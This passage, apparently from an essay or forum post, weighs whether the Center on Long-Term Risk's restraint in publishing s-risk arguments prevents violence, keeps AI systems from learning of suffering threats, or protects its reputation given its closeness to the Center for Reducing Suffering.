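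This is a poor way to prevent violence unless the extra 2,000 people are unusually dangerous. A reader inclined to drastic action can find the lottery argument anyway, and CLR can mainly influence what that person reads next. A sober public guide may do more good than silence. Silence is also a weak way to keep AI systems from learning about threats of astronomical suffering, for the reason Woods gave. Withholding a specific method that nobody else has described could still help.

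Restraint protects a group's reputation better, because funders can judge the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) by what CLR writes. But this protection is limited when groups are as close as CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS). In 2026, CLR was recommending CRS's fellowship to people interested in s-risks outside CLR's own priorities.
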